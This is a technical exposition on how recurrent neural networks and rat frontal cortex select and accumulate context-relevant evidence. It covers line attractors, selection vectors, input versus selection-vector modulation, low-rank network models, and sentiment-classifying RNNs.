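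For a mode with eigenvalue 1, the identities ρ_h = Wρ_r and s_r = Wᵀs_h convert the directions between activities and activations without dividing by the gains. They therefore work even if a unit is completely saturated, when its gain is zero and division is impossible.

A network of two tanh units illustrates the rules. Its matrix W has rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.8), and constant inputs of about −0.42 and 0.32 hold the units at activations of 0 and 0.88, where their gains are 1 and 0.5. A small pulse then reaches only the second unit. Values in the table are in units of this pulse's size.

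| | Activations | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | (0.8, 0.3), (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.6), (0.2, 0.4) |
| Eigenvalues | 1 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.2 |
| ρ | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| s | (0.25, 0.125) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Effective input | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| s·i | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Lasting displacement | (0.375, 0.25) | (0.375, 0.125) |
| Angle between s and ρ | 7° | 27° |

The activations go from (0, 1) through (0.3, 0.4) and (0.36, 0.28) towards (0.375, 0.25). The activities go from (0, 0.5) through (0.3, 0.2) and (0.36, 0.14) towards (0.375, 0.125). At every step, the second unit's activity has moved half as far as its activation. With ρ rescaled to length 1, the lasting movement would be 0.45 in activations and 0.40 in activities. The angle between s and ρ is almost four times as large in activities as in activations, although the network is the same.

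### Where an effect of context appears

Context changes the gains D but not the recurrent or input weights. When the linearized equations are written in terms of activations, the effective input u does not contain D, so context can act only through the recurrent matrix WD. In terms of activities, D multiplies both the recurrent weights and the input.

Suppose unit a holds a total by exciting itself with weight 1, and unit b inhibits a with weight −1. A motion pulse reaches both units equally, so u = (1, 1). The gain of a is always 1. The gain of b is 0.2 when motion is relevant and 1 when it is not.

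| Motion is | s in activations | i in activations | s in activities | i in activities | s·i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | (1, −0.2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| irrelevant | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

In activations, the input stays fixed and the selection vector turns, which is selection-vector modulation. In activities, the selection vector stays fixed and the input turns, which is input modulation. The network keeps 0.8 of the pulse in one context and none of it in the other, whichever description one uses. (Its weight matrix has rank one, and the next section explains why all such networks behave like this in activities.)

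With a third unit, the selection vector can change direction between contexts even when the variables are activities. Suppose the motion pulse reaches a and a new unit c, both with gain 1, and c excites b with weight 1. Unit b still inhibits a, and its gain still switches between 0.2 and 1. The effective input in activities is (1, 0, 1) in both contexts, because the pulse no longer directly reaches b, the unit whose gain changes. The selection vector is (1, −1, −0.2) when motion is relevant and (1, −1, −1) when it is not, so s·i is again 0.8 in the first context and 0 in the second.

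When a network is linearized in activities, context changes the effective input if it changes the gains of units that the stimulus reaches directly, and it changes the selection vector if it changes gains further along the path to the accumulated total. A context signal can do both. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) built a network of 30,000 units in which the stimulus reaches only the first of three populations and context changes the gains of the other two. The input direction therefore stayed constant across contexts while the selection vector turned. They wrote the equations of their networks in activations but linearized them in activities, which allowed them to detect either kind of modulation.

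Input modulation can appear in activities even when the signal arriving from outside is unchanged. In the two-unit example, the same pulse reaches b in both contexts, but b responds less when its gain is low. If sensory areas filtered the signal before it reached the network, u itself would change, and the change would appear in activations as well. Linearizing in activations therefore separates a change in the arriving signal from a change in the network's response to it, while linearizing in activities combines the two. This is one reason not to dismiss the older linearization altogether.

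### Reinterpreting the 2013 analysis

Mante and colleagues linearized their motion-and-colour network in activations, where the input vector i is the same in both contexts. If a motion pulse has a lasting effect in one context and none in the other, the selection vector s therefore has to change direction between them. To the extent that the linear approximation holds, s also has to be perpendicular to the irrelevant input, because otherwise the network would accumulate that input. Much of the finding about the selection vector therefore follows from the choice of variables and the network's success at the task.

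The interpretation of the pulse experiment also depends on the choice of variables. The immediate movement along the line, ρ·i, was about the same in both contexts. In activations, i cannot change between contexts, so this result shows only that ρ hardly turned relative to the input. In activities, the immediate push is Du, and its overlap with the line may depend on context.

In the rat study, Pagan and colleagues say that the importance of the linearization was unappreciated in 2013. They write in their supplement that any network with fixed inputs that solves such a task will show pure selection-vector modulation when linearized in activations, so the result reflects the analysis rather than the network. By contrast, according to the 2023 note, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) used activities in a study of sentiment analysis and could therefore examine how context changes the inputs.

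Some of the 2013 findings did not follow from the choice of variables. The network could have solved the task without forming approximate line attractors, and the selection vector could have varied along each line.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues characterize the mechanism of such networks by their eigenvalues and the directions of their left and right eigenvectors. Of these, only the eigenvalues are the same whether the network is described in activations or activities. The line attractor's direction in activities is ρ_r = Dρ_h, where ρ_h is its direction in activations and D depends on context. A line attractor that keeps the same direction across contexts in activations may therefore change direction in activities.

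To test whether the original conclusion also holds in activities, Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units each, from different random starting weights, on a version of the task with discrete pulses. When linearized in activities, most of these networks still relied mainly on changes in the selection vector. The 2013 description of what training tends to produce was therefore largely right, although its analysis could not have revealed the alternative. Because these were new networks trained on a related task, the result does not establish the exact mixture in the original study.

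### Other changes of variables

Multiplying by D is one example of a general change of variables. Let T be any invertible matrix, and describe the displacement by δ′ = Tδ. The linear rule δ_t = Mδ_{t−1} + i_t becomes

δ′_t = TMT⁻¹ δ′_{t−1} + T i_t

The attractor direction becomes Tρ. The selection vector becomes (T⁻¹)ᵀs, the inverse transpose of T times s, and so

s′·i′ = sᵀT⁻¹Ti = s·i

The same cancellation preserves s·ρ. T preserves angles and lengths only if it is a rotation or a reflection, possibly combined with scaling all units by the same factor.

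| Quantity | After a general change of variables |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalues and time constants | Same |
| s·ρ, s·i and the running total s·δ | Same, if ρ becomes Tρ without further rescaling |
| Whether an input has a lasting effect | Same |
| Angle between s and ρ, length of s, Henrici's index | Different |
| Immediate movement along the line, ρ·i | Different |

A change of variables can even reduce the angle to zero. For the sliding puck, with position a and velocity b, the equations were da/dt = wb and db/dt = −b, and the angle was 84 degrees for w = 10. Suppose we replace the position with a + wb, the place where the puck will come to rest. This quantity does not change while the puck slides, so the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, −1). It is symmetric, and ρ and s are both (1, 0). A kick now moves the first variable by w at once and relaxation adds nothing, whereas in the original variables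 relaxation produced the entire movement.

For any line attractor, a change of variables can align ρ and s. In the eigencoordinates V⁻¹δ, which the derivation of s·i used, both point along the first axis. Whether a network is non-normal therefore depends on the variables used to describe it.

If W is symmetric but the gains are unequal, s_h is parallel to Dρ_h, which is ρ_r, and s_r is parallel to ρ_h. The selection vector for activations is therefore parallel to the line-attractor direction for activities, and vice versa, so the angle between the two directions is the same in both descriptions. In the variables √D δh, halfway between the two descriptions, the matrix √D W √D is symmetric, so the angle is zero.

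A change of variables T that is the same in both contexts cannot turn selection-vector modulation into input modulation, because an input or selection vector that was constant across contexts stays constant. Analyses of activations and activities can attribute modulation differently only because the matrix D that connects the two sets of variables depends on context. Rescaling each neuron's recorded firing rate by a constant, a common step in data analysis, changes the angle between s and ρ but does not affect whether modulation is attributed to the input or the selection vector.

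### When one set of variables has a better claim

A large angle has physical meaning only if lengths in the chosen variables do. One way to give lengths a meaning is through noise, which Zhang and colleagues added independently to the activations. In the tanh example, if this noise has variance 1 per step, the variance of the running total grows by |s_h|² = 0.078 per step. In activities, the same noise has variance 1 in the first unit but 0.25 in the second, and the formula sᵀΣs again gives 0.078. Assuming equal noise in the activities would instead give |s_r|² = 0.125, which is 60% too high. Isotropic noise is therefore an assumption about particular variables, and the link between noise and the angle holds only in those variables.

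Errors in the weights do not favour either description. A weight error δW changes WD by δW D, and changes DW by D δW. Both lead to the same shift in the slow eigenvalue:

δλ ≈ s_hᵀ δW ρ_r

The formula combines the selection vector in activations with the attractor direction in activities, because a connection carries the sending unit's output to the receiving unit's net input. If every weight in the tanh example has an independent error with standard deviation ε, the standard deviation of the eigenvalue shift is ε|s_h||ρ_r| = 0.88ε. The earlier rule ε/cos θ, derived for equal errors in the entries of M, would give 1.01ε in activations and 1.12ε in activities.

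Activities are the natural variables for recordings of spikes because they correspond to firing rates. Pagan and colleagues estimated each rat's choice axis separately in the two contexts and found an average angle of 1.6 degrees between the two axes. This is evidence that the line attractor has the same direction in both contexts when expressed in firing rates. If it does, the corresponding directions in activations are parallel only if context changes the gains of all the neurons involved by the same factor.

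Injected current acts on a neuron's net input. If an experimenter could inject a brief current into one neuron at a time and measure the lasting change in the stored total, the results would be the components of s_h. Spike recordings from the same experiment would give ρ_r. The experimenter would also have to measure the gains to find the angle between s and ρ in either description.

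## Changing the input or changing the selection vector

A network can use a stimulus in one context and ignore it in another only if s·i, the dot product of the selection vector s and the effective input i, is larger when the stimulus is relevant. Context can increase s·i by changing i, s, or both. Pagan and colleagues worked out how much each change contributes and then tried to measure this in rats. The variables here are activities (the units' outputs) because context cannot change the effective input when the networks they studied are described in terms of activations.

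### Splitting the effect of context

Let s_rel and i_rel be the two vectors when a stimulus is relevant, and s_irr and i_irr the vectors when it is irrelevant. A bar marks the average over the two contexts, and Δ marks the difference, relevant minus irrelevant. Then s_rel = s̄ + Δs/2 and s_irr = s̄ − Δs/2, and the same holds for i. The quantity to explain is

Δ(s·i) = s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr

When these expressions are multiplied out, s̄·ī and Δs·Δi/4 appear in both products and cancel. What remains is

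Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

The term s̄·Δi is the input modulation, and Δs·ī is the selection-vector modulation. The equation is exact however large the changes are, but using averages is a choice that splits the joint effect of the two changes equally between the terms. The sum s_irr·Δi + Δs·i_rel is also exact, but it assigns the whole joint effect to the selection vector.

Input modulation splits again if the line attractor has the same direction ρ in both contexts. The change Δi then has a part along the line, ρ(ρ·Δi), and a perpendicular part, Δi_⊥. Both selection vectors satisfy s·ρ = 1, so their average does too, and

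Δ(s·i) = ρ·Δi + s̄·Δi_⊥ + Δs·ī

Pagan and colleagues call ρ·Δi direct input modulation and s̄·Δi_⊥ indirect input modulation. They plot each network as a point in a triangle according to the percentage that each of the three terms contributes. Each corner represents one pure mechanism. They place every network that solves the task inside this triangle, but strictly, that requires that no term be negative. Solving the task only requires the total to be positive, so one term could be negative.

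A change in the selection vector s has to occur in the recurrent circuit that accumulates the evidence, but a change in the input i could occur in a sensory area, in the pathway from there to the decision circuit, or in the gains of the decision circuit's own units.

### Which part acts at once

Just after a pulse, the state has moved ρ·i along the line, and after relaxation it has moved s·i. The differential pulse response is this movement in the relevant context minus that in the irrelevant one. It starts at ρ·Δi, the direct term, and ends at Δ(s·i). The indirect term and the selection-vector term contribute only as the state relaxes.

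The two-unit network in which b decays and drives a with strength w can combine all three. Its attractor direction is ρ = (1, 0) and its selection vector is s = (1, w). Suppose that w is 1 when the stimulus is relevant and 0 when it is not, and that a pulse pushes the state by (1, 3) in the first case and by (0, 1) in the second. The network keeps 4 of the relevant pulse and nothing of the irrelevant one. The averages are s̄ = (1, 0.5) and ī = (0.5, 2), the differences are Δs = (0, 1) and Δi = (1, 2), and the three terms are

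- direct input modulation: ρ·Δi = 1
- indirect input modulation: s̄·Δi_⊥ = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- selection-vector modulation: Δs·ī = 1 × 2 = 2

The differential pulse response is 4 − 3e^(−t). It starts at 1, reaches 2.90 after one time unit and 3.59 after two, and approaches 4.

Early filtering of irrelevant signals, also called early gating, is the special case i_irr = 0. If the selection vector stays the same, gating is direct when the relevant input lies along the line attractor and indirect when it is perpendicular to it. Gating can therefore act quickly or slowly, and Pagan and colleagues give an example of each.

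### Rats that judge where a sound comes from or how high it is

Pagan and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of the monkeys' motion-and-colour task. After a one-second cue indicating the context, a rat heard very short tones at random times for 1.3 seconds, at a rate of about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz). In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The context stayed the same for at least 30 trials, and the rats adjusted to a new one within four trials. Most rats learned the task in two to five months.

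The tones serve the same purpose as the pulses that Mante and colleagues applied to their network. Because the experimenters know when each tone arrived, they can estimate how a single tone affects the neurons and the choice.

The recordings cover 3,495 neurons in seven rats, with 3,285 from the frontal orienting fields of five rats and 210 from the medial prefrontal cortex of the other two. The frontal orienting fields help a rat decide which way to turn, and silencing them with light in three rats reduced accuracy. One rat contributed 2,047 neurons and another only 54, so the estimates are much less certain for some rats than for others.

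The trial-averaged activity looked much like that of the monkeys, with location and frequency both visible whether or not they were relevant. While the tones played, the activity related to the coming choice moved along a nearly straight line, the choice axis, which serves as an estimate of ρ. The axes for the two contexts were only 1.6 degrees apart on average, and in six of the seven rats the angle did not differ significantly from the angle obtained with shuffled context labels. This supports using a single ρ in the three-part split.

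To estimate the differential pulse response, the researchers modelled each neuron's firing in 20-millisecond steps, as a sum of contributions from the choice, the context, the time in the trial and every pulse. The model gave each neuron a separate 0.65-second response to each type of pulse, location or frequency, in each context. The researchers then combined these responses across a rat's neurons and projected them onto the choice axis. For each pulse type, they subtracted the response in the context where it was irrelevant from the response in the context where it was relevant.

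The slope of a fitted straight line summarises each resulting curve. In artificial networks with a known mechanism, this slope fell steadily as the direct share grew. In the rats, the slopes were zero or positive and varied widely. A rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for frequency, so the same animal seems to use different mixtures for the two features.

### From neural slopes to behaviour

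If a rat decides according to its position on the choice axis, these slopes should affect its behaviour. If the rat commits to a choice at time T, a pulse at time t has T − t in which to act, so context should change the pulse's influence on the choice by the value of the differential pulse response after that interval. In the two-unit example, a pulse three time units before the decision moves the total 3.85 further when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant, while a pulse immediately before the decision moves it only 1 further. The behavioural effect, plotted against the time of the pulse, is a mirror image of the neural curve, so its slope has the opposite sign. If the whole effect is direct, both curves are flat.

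Pagan and colleagues estimated the behavioural curve from choices alone. They divided the stimulus into 26 bins of 50 milliseconds and, for each context, fitted a weight for the influence of evidence in each bin on the choice. The difference between contexts varied greatly in shape across 18 rats, although all of them performed well. For the seven recorded rats, with two features each, the correlation between the neural and behavioural slopes was −0.73 (p < 0.01). The researchers took neural slopes from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and behavioural slopes from those in the second half, so the same pulses could not create the relationship by chance.

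This result is impressive for two such different measurements, but it comes from seven animals, and within each feature alone the correlation is −0.71 and reaches only p < 0.1. It also supports the claim that rats decide from their position on the choice axis more strongly than the claim that direct input modulation sets the slopes. If the accumulated total grew by itself in the relevant context, as it did in the monkey model with an unstable midpoint, the neural response would also rise over time, and early pulses would again have a larger effect on the choice.

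### Trained and engineered networks

The 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained on this task were densest near the selection-vector corner of the triangle. To test whether other mixtures could also solve the task, they created networks with those mixtures by changing only the input weights of trained networks.

The method relies on the fact that the terms depend linearly on those weights. Let u hold the input weights for one stimulus, so that its effective input is Du, where D is the gain matrix and differs between contexts. Then

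- direct input modulation = u·(ΔD ρ)
- indirect input modulation = u·(ΔD s̄_⊥)
- selection-vector modulation = u·(D̄ Δs)

Here s̄_⊥ is the part of s̄ perpendicular to ρ. Sensory inputs are off at the fixed points, so changing u does not affect the fixed points, the gains or the two directions. To obtain a chosen mixture, one sets these three products to the desired values and also requires u·(D_irr s_irr) = 0, so that the network ignores the stimulus when it is irrelevant. With 100 weights and four linear conditions, there are usually many solutions. The mixtures for location and frequency can be chosen independently.

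The engineered networks covered the whole triangle and performed the task. All of them, including those with no selection-vector modulation, produced averaged trajectories that resembled those of the animals. Such trajectories had been an important reason for taking the trained network of Mante and colleagues as a model of the brain, but they now appear compatible with any of the three mechanisms. The clustering of trained networks in one corner results from training and need not occur in rats.

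### What the rat data leave undecided

The slope of the differential pulse response distinguishes direct input modulation from the other two mechanisms but cannot distinguish those two from each other. The table shows three versions of the two-unit network, the first of which is the network from the earlier example. The response of a is the same in all three versions, at all times and in both contexts.

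| w, relevant / irrelevant | Pulse, relevant | Pulse, irrelevant | Direct | Indirect | Selection vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 / 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Recording b would distinguish these networks, because an irrelevant pulse changes b by 1, 0 or 3, depending on the network. In a cortical recording, activity can leave the choice axis in hundreds of directions. The experimenter needs s to know which of these directions change the total, and the study could not observe s. Pagan and colleagues say that their analysis cannot distinguish a change in recurrent dynamics from a change in the input.

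Selection-vector modulation can also be mistaken for direct input modulation when the recurrent dynamics are very fast. If the state relaxes within one 20-millisecond bin, the modulation looks immediate. Pagan and colleagues reply that the measured speeds varied smoothly across rats, which suggests that in most of them the dynamics were slow enough for the method to detect.

### Why a rank-one network cannot turn its selection vector

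One class of networks can only use input modulation. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied networks whose weights are the sum of a random matrix and a structured low-rank matrix. They showed how to predict the activity from the geometry of a few vectors, and a rank-two structure was enough for a context-dependent task. Later work often leaves out the random part, and in the simplest case the weights have the rank-one form W = αβᵀ described earlier.

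In activities, the linearized weight matrix is DW = (Dα)βᵀ. Multiplying it by βᵀ on the left gives

βᵀDW = (β·Dα)βᵀ

so β is a left eigenvector whatever the gains are. A line attractor requires β·Dα = 1 in each context. The attractor direction is then parallel to Dα, which may change with context, and the selection vector is parallel to β, which cannot change because it consists of weights.

This proves that the direction of s is fixed, but Δs also depends on the length of s. With ρ scaled to length 1, the selection vector is s = |Dα|β, and |Dα| could differ between contexts. If the attractor direction is the same in both contexts, the two vectors Dα are parallel, and they are equal because both have a dot product of 1 with β. The selection vector is then the same in both contexts, so selection-vector modulation is exactly zero. If the attractor direction changes between contexts, the length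 of s may change too, but this multiplies the effect of every input by the same factor and cannot make the network accept one input and reject another.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the result in 100 trained rank-one networks of 512 units. All selection occurred in the inputs, but the averaged trajectories still clearly showed the irrelevant stimulus.

According to Pagan and colleagues, Dubreuil and co-workers showed in 2022 that rank-one networks can solve the task if their units belong to at least two populations with different connectivity. The theory that Zhang and colleagues use for large networks explains why one population is not enough. If the weights within a population follow a joint Gaussian distribution, that population's contribution to any coupling is proportional to its average gain. Context therefore scales the couplings of both stimuli by the same factor when there is only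 one population, but with two, context can lower the gain of the units that mainly carry the irrelevant stimulus.

In 2022, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic trained rank-one networks to imitate the activity of full-rank ones, with fairly good results. This seemed to suggest that ordinary trained networks also work by a kind of gating inside the decision circuit. Pagan and colleagues reply that the imitation can match the activity without matching the mechanism. A rank-one network has no selection-vector modulation, which is the mechanism trained full-rank networks mostly rely on. But Pagan and colleagues concede that rank-one networks can have any ratio of direct to indirect modulation, so these networks remain consistent with everything measured in the rats.

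### A rank-three network that turns its selection vector

To get selection-vector modulation and nothing else, Zhang and colleagues gave the weight matrix three terms:

W = (m_d n_dᵀ + m_1 n_1ᵀ + m_2 n_2ᵀ)/N

Each n reads from the units and each m writes to them. The term with subscript d maintains the running total, and the other two carry intermediate signals, one for each stimulus. A pulse of stimulus 1 has no overlap with n_d, so it cannot change the total directly. It activates the pattern m_1 through n_1, and n_d then reads that pattern into the total.

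Context controls this last step. The pattern m_1 spans two populations, each with a third of the units, and n_d reads it with weight −g from one population and +1 from the other. The number g, about 0.61 for tanh units, is the average gain of a population that receives a context signal, while the gain without a signal is about 1. In context 1, the signal reaches the population with the negative weight, and the coupling from the intermediate pattern to the total is

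E_1 = (−g × g + 1 × 1)/3 ≈ 0.21

In context 2, the signal reaches the other population instead:

E_1 = (−g × 1 + 1 × g)/3 = 0

The two routes cancel, so stimulus 1 does not affect the total. For stimulus 2 the weights are reversed, so its coupling E_2 is 0 in context 1 and 0.21 in context 2. The pulse enters through the remaining population, so its effective input stays constant.

The selection vector of this network is proportional to

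n_d + E_1 n_1 + E_2 n_2

The selection vector s satisfies sᵀDW = sᵀ because n_d has overlap 1 with Dm_d, E_1 with Dm_1 and E_2 with Dm_2, and the other overlaps are zero in a large network. The vectors n_d, n_1 and n_2 are fixed weights, so context can change the direction of s only through the couplings E_1 and E_2. The selection vector is parallel to n_d + 0.21 n_1 in context 1 and to n_d + 0.21 n_2 in context 2.

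### Extra dimensions as extra links

Zhang and colleagues generalise this by following the signal from the input to the total. If a pulse can travel both directly and through an intermediate pattern, the total coupling is

E_total = E(input→total) + E(input→pattern) E(pattern→total)

Context can change any of the three links. The effect of the change is

ΔE_total = ΔE(input→total) + ΔE(input→pattern) Ē(pattern→total) + Ē(input→pattern) ΔE(pattern→total)

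The first two terms come from links that start at the input, and together they make up the input modulation. The last term comes from a later link and is the selection-vector modulation. Zhang and colleagues show that this split matches the one by Pagan and colleagues, provided that Dm_d has the same length in both contexts. A rank-one network has only the link from the input to the total, so it has no later link for context to change.

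As the number of intermediate patterns grows, the links that start at them come to outnumber those that start at the input. If each of L patterns can feed all the later ones and the total, L + 1 links start at the input and L(L + 1)/2 start at the patterns. With one pattern, these numbers are 2 and 1, and with ten they are 11 and 55. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected networks with higher-dimensional connectivity to rely more on selection-vector modulation. Training may not use all the links equally, so they tested this expectation on trained networks of 128 units.

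They measured dimensionality by the effective dimension, the sum of the squared singular values of W divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and never exceeds the matrix's rank. To vary it, they trained networks with different penalties on large weights, since stronger penalties push W towards rank one. The rank correlation between effective dimension and the share of selection-vector modulation was 0.92. This may explain why the 1,000 networks of Pagan and colleagues clustered where they did. Unless something in training favours simple connectivity, most of the available links come after the input.

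### Looking for the extra dimensions in activity

An intermediate pattern should be visible in the neurons' responses. After a pulse, the input signal decays as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the time constant of a unit, while the total rises and stays up. An intermediate pattern driven by the input follows (t/τ)e^(−t/τ), so it peaks after one time constant and then fades. Zhang and colleagues found units with such humped responses in a high-dimensional trained network, while the units of a low-dimensional one mostly either decayed or rose and stayed up.

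To get a population-level measure, they decomposed all the pulse responses into a few shared time courses, one persistent and the rest transient. They then calculated how much of the transient variance was not captured by the first transient time course. This index requires only recorded activity, and it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection-vector modulation.

A reviewer of the article objected that the index might fail in a brain, where many neurons have activity unrelated to the task, which adds dimensions without contributing to the decision. Zhang and colleagues tested this by doubling the size of 75 trained networks with units that received the stimulus but had no connection to the original units or the output. The computation was unchanged, but the correlation disappeared. They also searched each original network for a ten-dimensional part of its activity that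 they could remove without affecting the output. That part accounted for little of the variance, so almost all of the activity in those networks served the task, which explains why the index had worked. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is unlikely to be true of higher brain areas.

They also constructed a more troubling counterexample, a pair of networks with the same activity in every unit. In both, stimulus 1 drives one intermediate pattern in every context and a second pattern only when the stimulus is relevant. One network's total receives the second pattern through a constant link, which is input modulation. The other network's total receives the first pattern through a link that works only in the relevant context, which is selection-vector modulation. No index based on activity alone could tell these networks apart, however many neurons it included. Distinguishing them requires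 knowing the connections or perturbing the activity.

### Latent circuits and gating

Langdon and Engel fitted a small, readable circuit to the activity of a large trained network. As Pagan and colleagues describe it, this "latent circuit" has eight units: two for the choices, two for each stimulus feature and two for the contexts. The context units suppress the units that represent the irrelevant feature, so little of the irrelevant signal reaches the choice units. In the three-part split, this is pure indirect input modulation, because context changes the response of units that receive the stimulus and these units then drive the choice.

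This account is appealing because it gives every unit a stated role, which a selection vector with a hundred entries does not. Pagan and colleagues object that the fit allowed each stimulus to enter only through its own units and the choice to leave only through the choice units. It is not yet clear whether a less constrained circuit would show the same mechanism. The objection is partly convincing because an eight-unit circuit with no units between the stimulus and the choice leaves little opportunity for a change further along the path. Still, the rat data do not rule out indirect input modulation.

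Flesch and co-workers argued for gating in 2022. According to Pagan and colleagues, Flesch's group trained feedforward networks, which do not accumulate evidence, and found that small initial weights led the networks to suppress irrelevant input. This matched brain scans of people who saw all the evidence at once. Flesch's group also reanalysed the monkey recordings of Mante and colleagues and reported that irrelevant signals had largely disappeared by the end of the stimulus. In 2023, the two groups published a joint statement that upheld the original analysis of the monkey data. The conclusions about the human scans were unaffected, so gating may well be the correct explanation for tasks that do not require accumulation.

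The wider dispute about gating remains open, and Pagan and colleagues cite experiments on both sides. They caution against a common argument for gating, that decision areas represent irrelevant evidence more weakly. As the earlier examples showed, an input's size does not determine its lasting effect.

Flesch and co-workers also described a recurrent version of their model. Each of its units adds up one kind of evidence by exciting itself with weight 1, and context silences the units for the irrelevant feature. Consider one motion unit and one colour unit. A motion pulse pushes the state by (1, 0) in the motion context and has no effect in the colour context. The selection vector is (1, 0) in the first context and (0, 1) in the second, so

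s̄·Δi = (½, ½)·(1, 0) = ½

Δs·ī = (1, −1)·(½, 0) = ½

Pagan and colleagues therefore place this model halfway between direct input modulation and selection-vector modulation. But the triangle relies on a fixed attractor direction ρ, and here ρ turns by 90 degrees because the total moves from the motion unit to the colour unit.

### When the line attractor turns too

For such cases, the split needs a fourth term. In every context s = ρ + s_⊥, where s_⊥ is the part of the selection vector perpendicular to that context's attractor. The change in s is therefore Δρ + Δs_⊥, and

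Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi_∥ + s̄·Δi_⊥ + Δs_⊥·ī + Δρ·ī

The parallel and perpendicular parts of Δi now refer to the average of the two attractor directions. Pagan and colleagues call the last term line-attractor modulation, and their triangle becomes a tetrahedron. In the model by Flesch and co-workers, s equals ρ in both contexts, so s_⊥ is zero. The half of the effect assigned to the selection vector in the triangle comes entirely from the change in the attractor's direction.

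The extension was a response to recordings by Okazawa and co-workers (2021) of monkey parietal cortex, where the choice axis rotated between two tasks. The extension also weakens the test used in the rats. If the attractor turns, the same input has a different projection onto the line in each context from the start, so an immediate difference no longer implies direct input modulation. This is probably a small concern for the rats, because two unit vectors 1.6 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 0.028, so the fourth term is at most about 3% of the length of the average input. That term could matter only if the network keeps a very small part of each pulse.

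A shift in the attractor direction may matter more for artificial networks. In their reply to the reviewers, Zhang and colleagues report that this direction changes between contexts in trained networks with weak penalties on their weights. These networks have high-dimensional connectivity and the largest apparent share of selection-vector modulation. That share is calculated from all of Δs·ī, which includes Δρ·ī, so some of the apparent change in how the network selects its input may be a change in the direction along which it stores the total.

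## Recurrent networks that classify the sentiment of reviews

A network that reads a restaurant review and judges whether it is positive or negative has to accumulate evidence word by word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested whether such networks do this with a line attractor and a selection vector, although nobody had designed the networks or the task around that theory. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) then examined phrases such as "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another, in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. Both studies used network types that were then standard for text, but large language models have since largely displaced them.

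### Four architectures and three sets of reviews

The 2019 study compared four architectures. The simplest, the vanilla network, passes a weighted sum of its state and its input through a nonlinearity. The other three have gates, multipliers that the network recomputes at every step and that set how much of the old state each unit keeps. They are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the update gate network. The last is the simplest of the gated ones. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, write its update as

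h_t = g h_{t−1} + (1 − g) c

where g is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, and c is a candidate value that depends on the old state and the new word. A unit with g close to 1 keeps nearly all of its old value, so a gated network can easily have a slow mode.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained each architecture on three datasets: 500,000 reviews from Yelp, 50,000 strongly worded film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the network that did best on held-out data for each combination of architecture and dataset. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp.

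Two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the trained network's activity over 1,000 test reviews, although the activity of individual units looked complicated. In an untrained network, the activity was spread over many more dimensions. During a review, the trained network's state started near the middle of the space spanned by these few components and moved in steps towards one end or the other. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" moved it in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly moved it.

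To see whether the state stays close to fixed points, the researchers started the network from states that occur during real reviews and ran it without input. The state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The researchers then searched for fixed points and found about 500 in each network. These points lay along a slightly curved line that pointed in roughly the same direction as the readout vector.

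At these points the slowest mode of the LSTM had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word). The next two modes had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest decayed faster. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a word near the start arrives about 170 tokens before the end. By the end, about 84% of its contribution to the slowest mode remains, compared with about 18% of its contribution to the next two. The opening of a review can therefore influence the classification mainly through the slowest mode.

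### Separate tests of the left and right eigenvectors

A line of slow points shows that the network could store a total, but not that it adds up sentiment. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore ran a different test on each of the slowest mode's two eigenvectors.

The researchers compared the left eigenvector s with 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, chosen using a simple classifier based on word counts. At each fixed point, they computed s·i for every word and averaged the result over each group. All along the line, positive and negative words gave averages of opposite sign, and neutral words gave averages near zero.

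They compared the right eigenvector ρ with the line attractor by measuring ρ's overlap with the main axis of the fixed points. The overlap was high at nearly every fixed point, and far higher than for random vectors. Neither result implies the other. A network might have a good line attractor but have words of different sentiment all push its state the same way along the line, or it might separate the words along a mode that does not run along the line.

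The earlier two-unit network, with ρ = (1, 0) and s = (1, −1), shows how the two vectors determine a word's effect. The study gives no numbers for individual words, so suppose that "amazing" pushes the state by (0.3, 0.1) and "the" pushes it by (0.01, 0.01). "Amazing" immediately moves the state 0.3 along the line, and relaxation then reduces this displacement to s·i = 0.2. If the slow mode has a time constant of 1,000 tokens instead of lasting forever, the displacement is still about 0.17 after 170 words. "The" moves the state 0.01 along the line, and relaxation removes all of it.

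Both tests have weaknesses. Averaging over 100 words can hide a lot of overlap between individual words of different groups. The groups also come from a word-counting classifier, so the test on s partly measures whether two good classifiers agree. Random vectors are an easy standard to beat in the test on ρ, because two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 0.06.

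The study does not report the angle between s and ρ, which is a more serious gap for judging how far apart the two directions lie. The angle would have been easy to report because, with the researchers' scaling, the length of s alone determines it, but they don't report that length either. Their plots show both vectors projected onto the plane of the top two principal components, which does not preserve angles. They call the recurrent Jacobian non-normal, but that does not determine the size of the angle.

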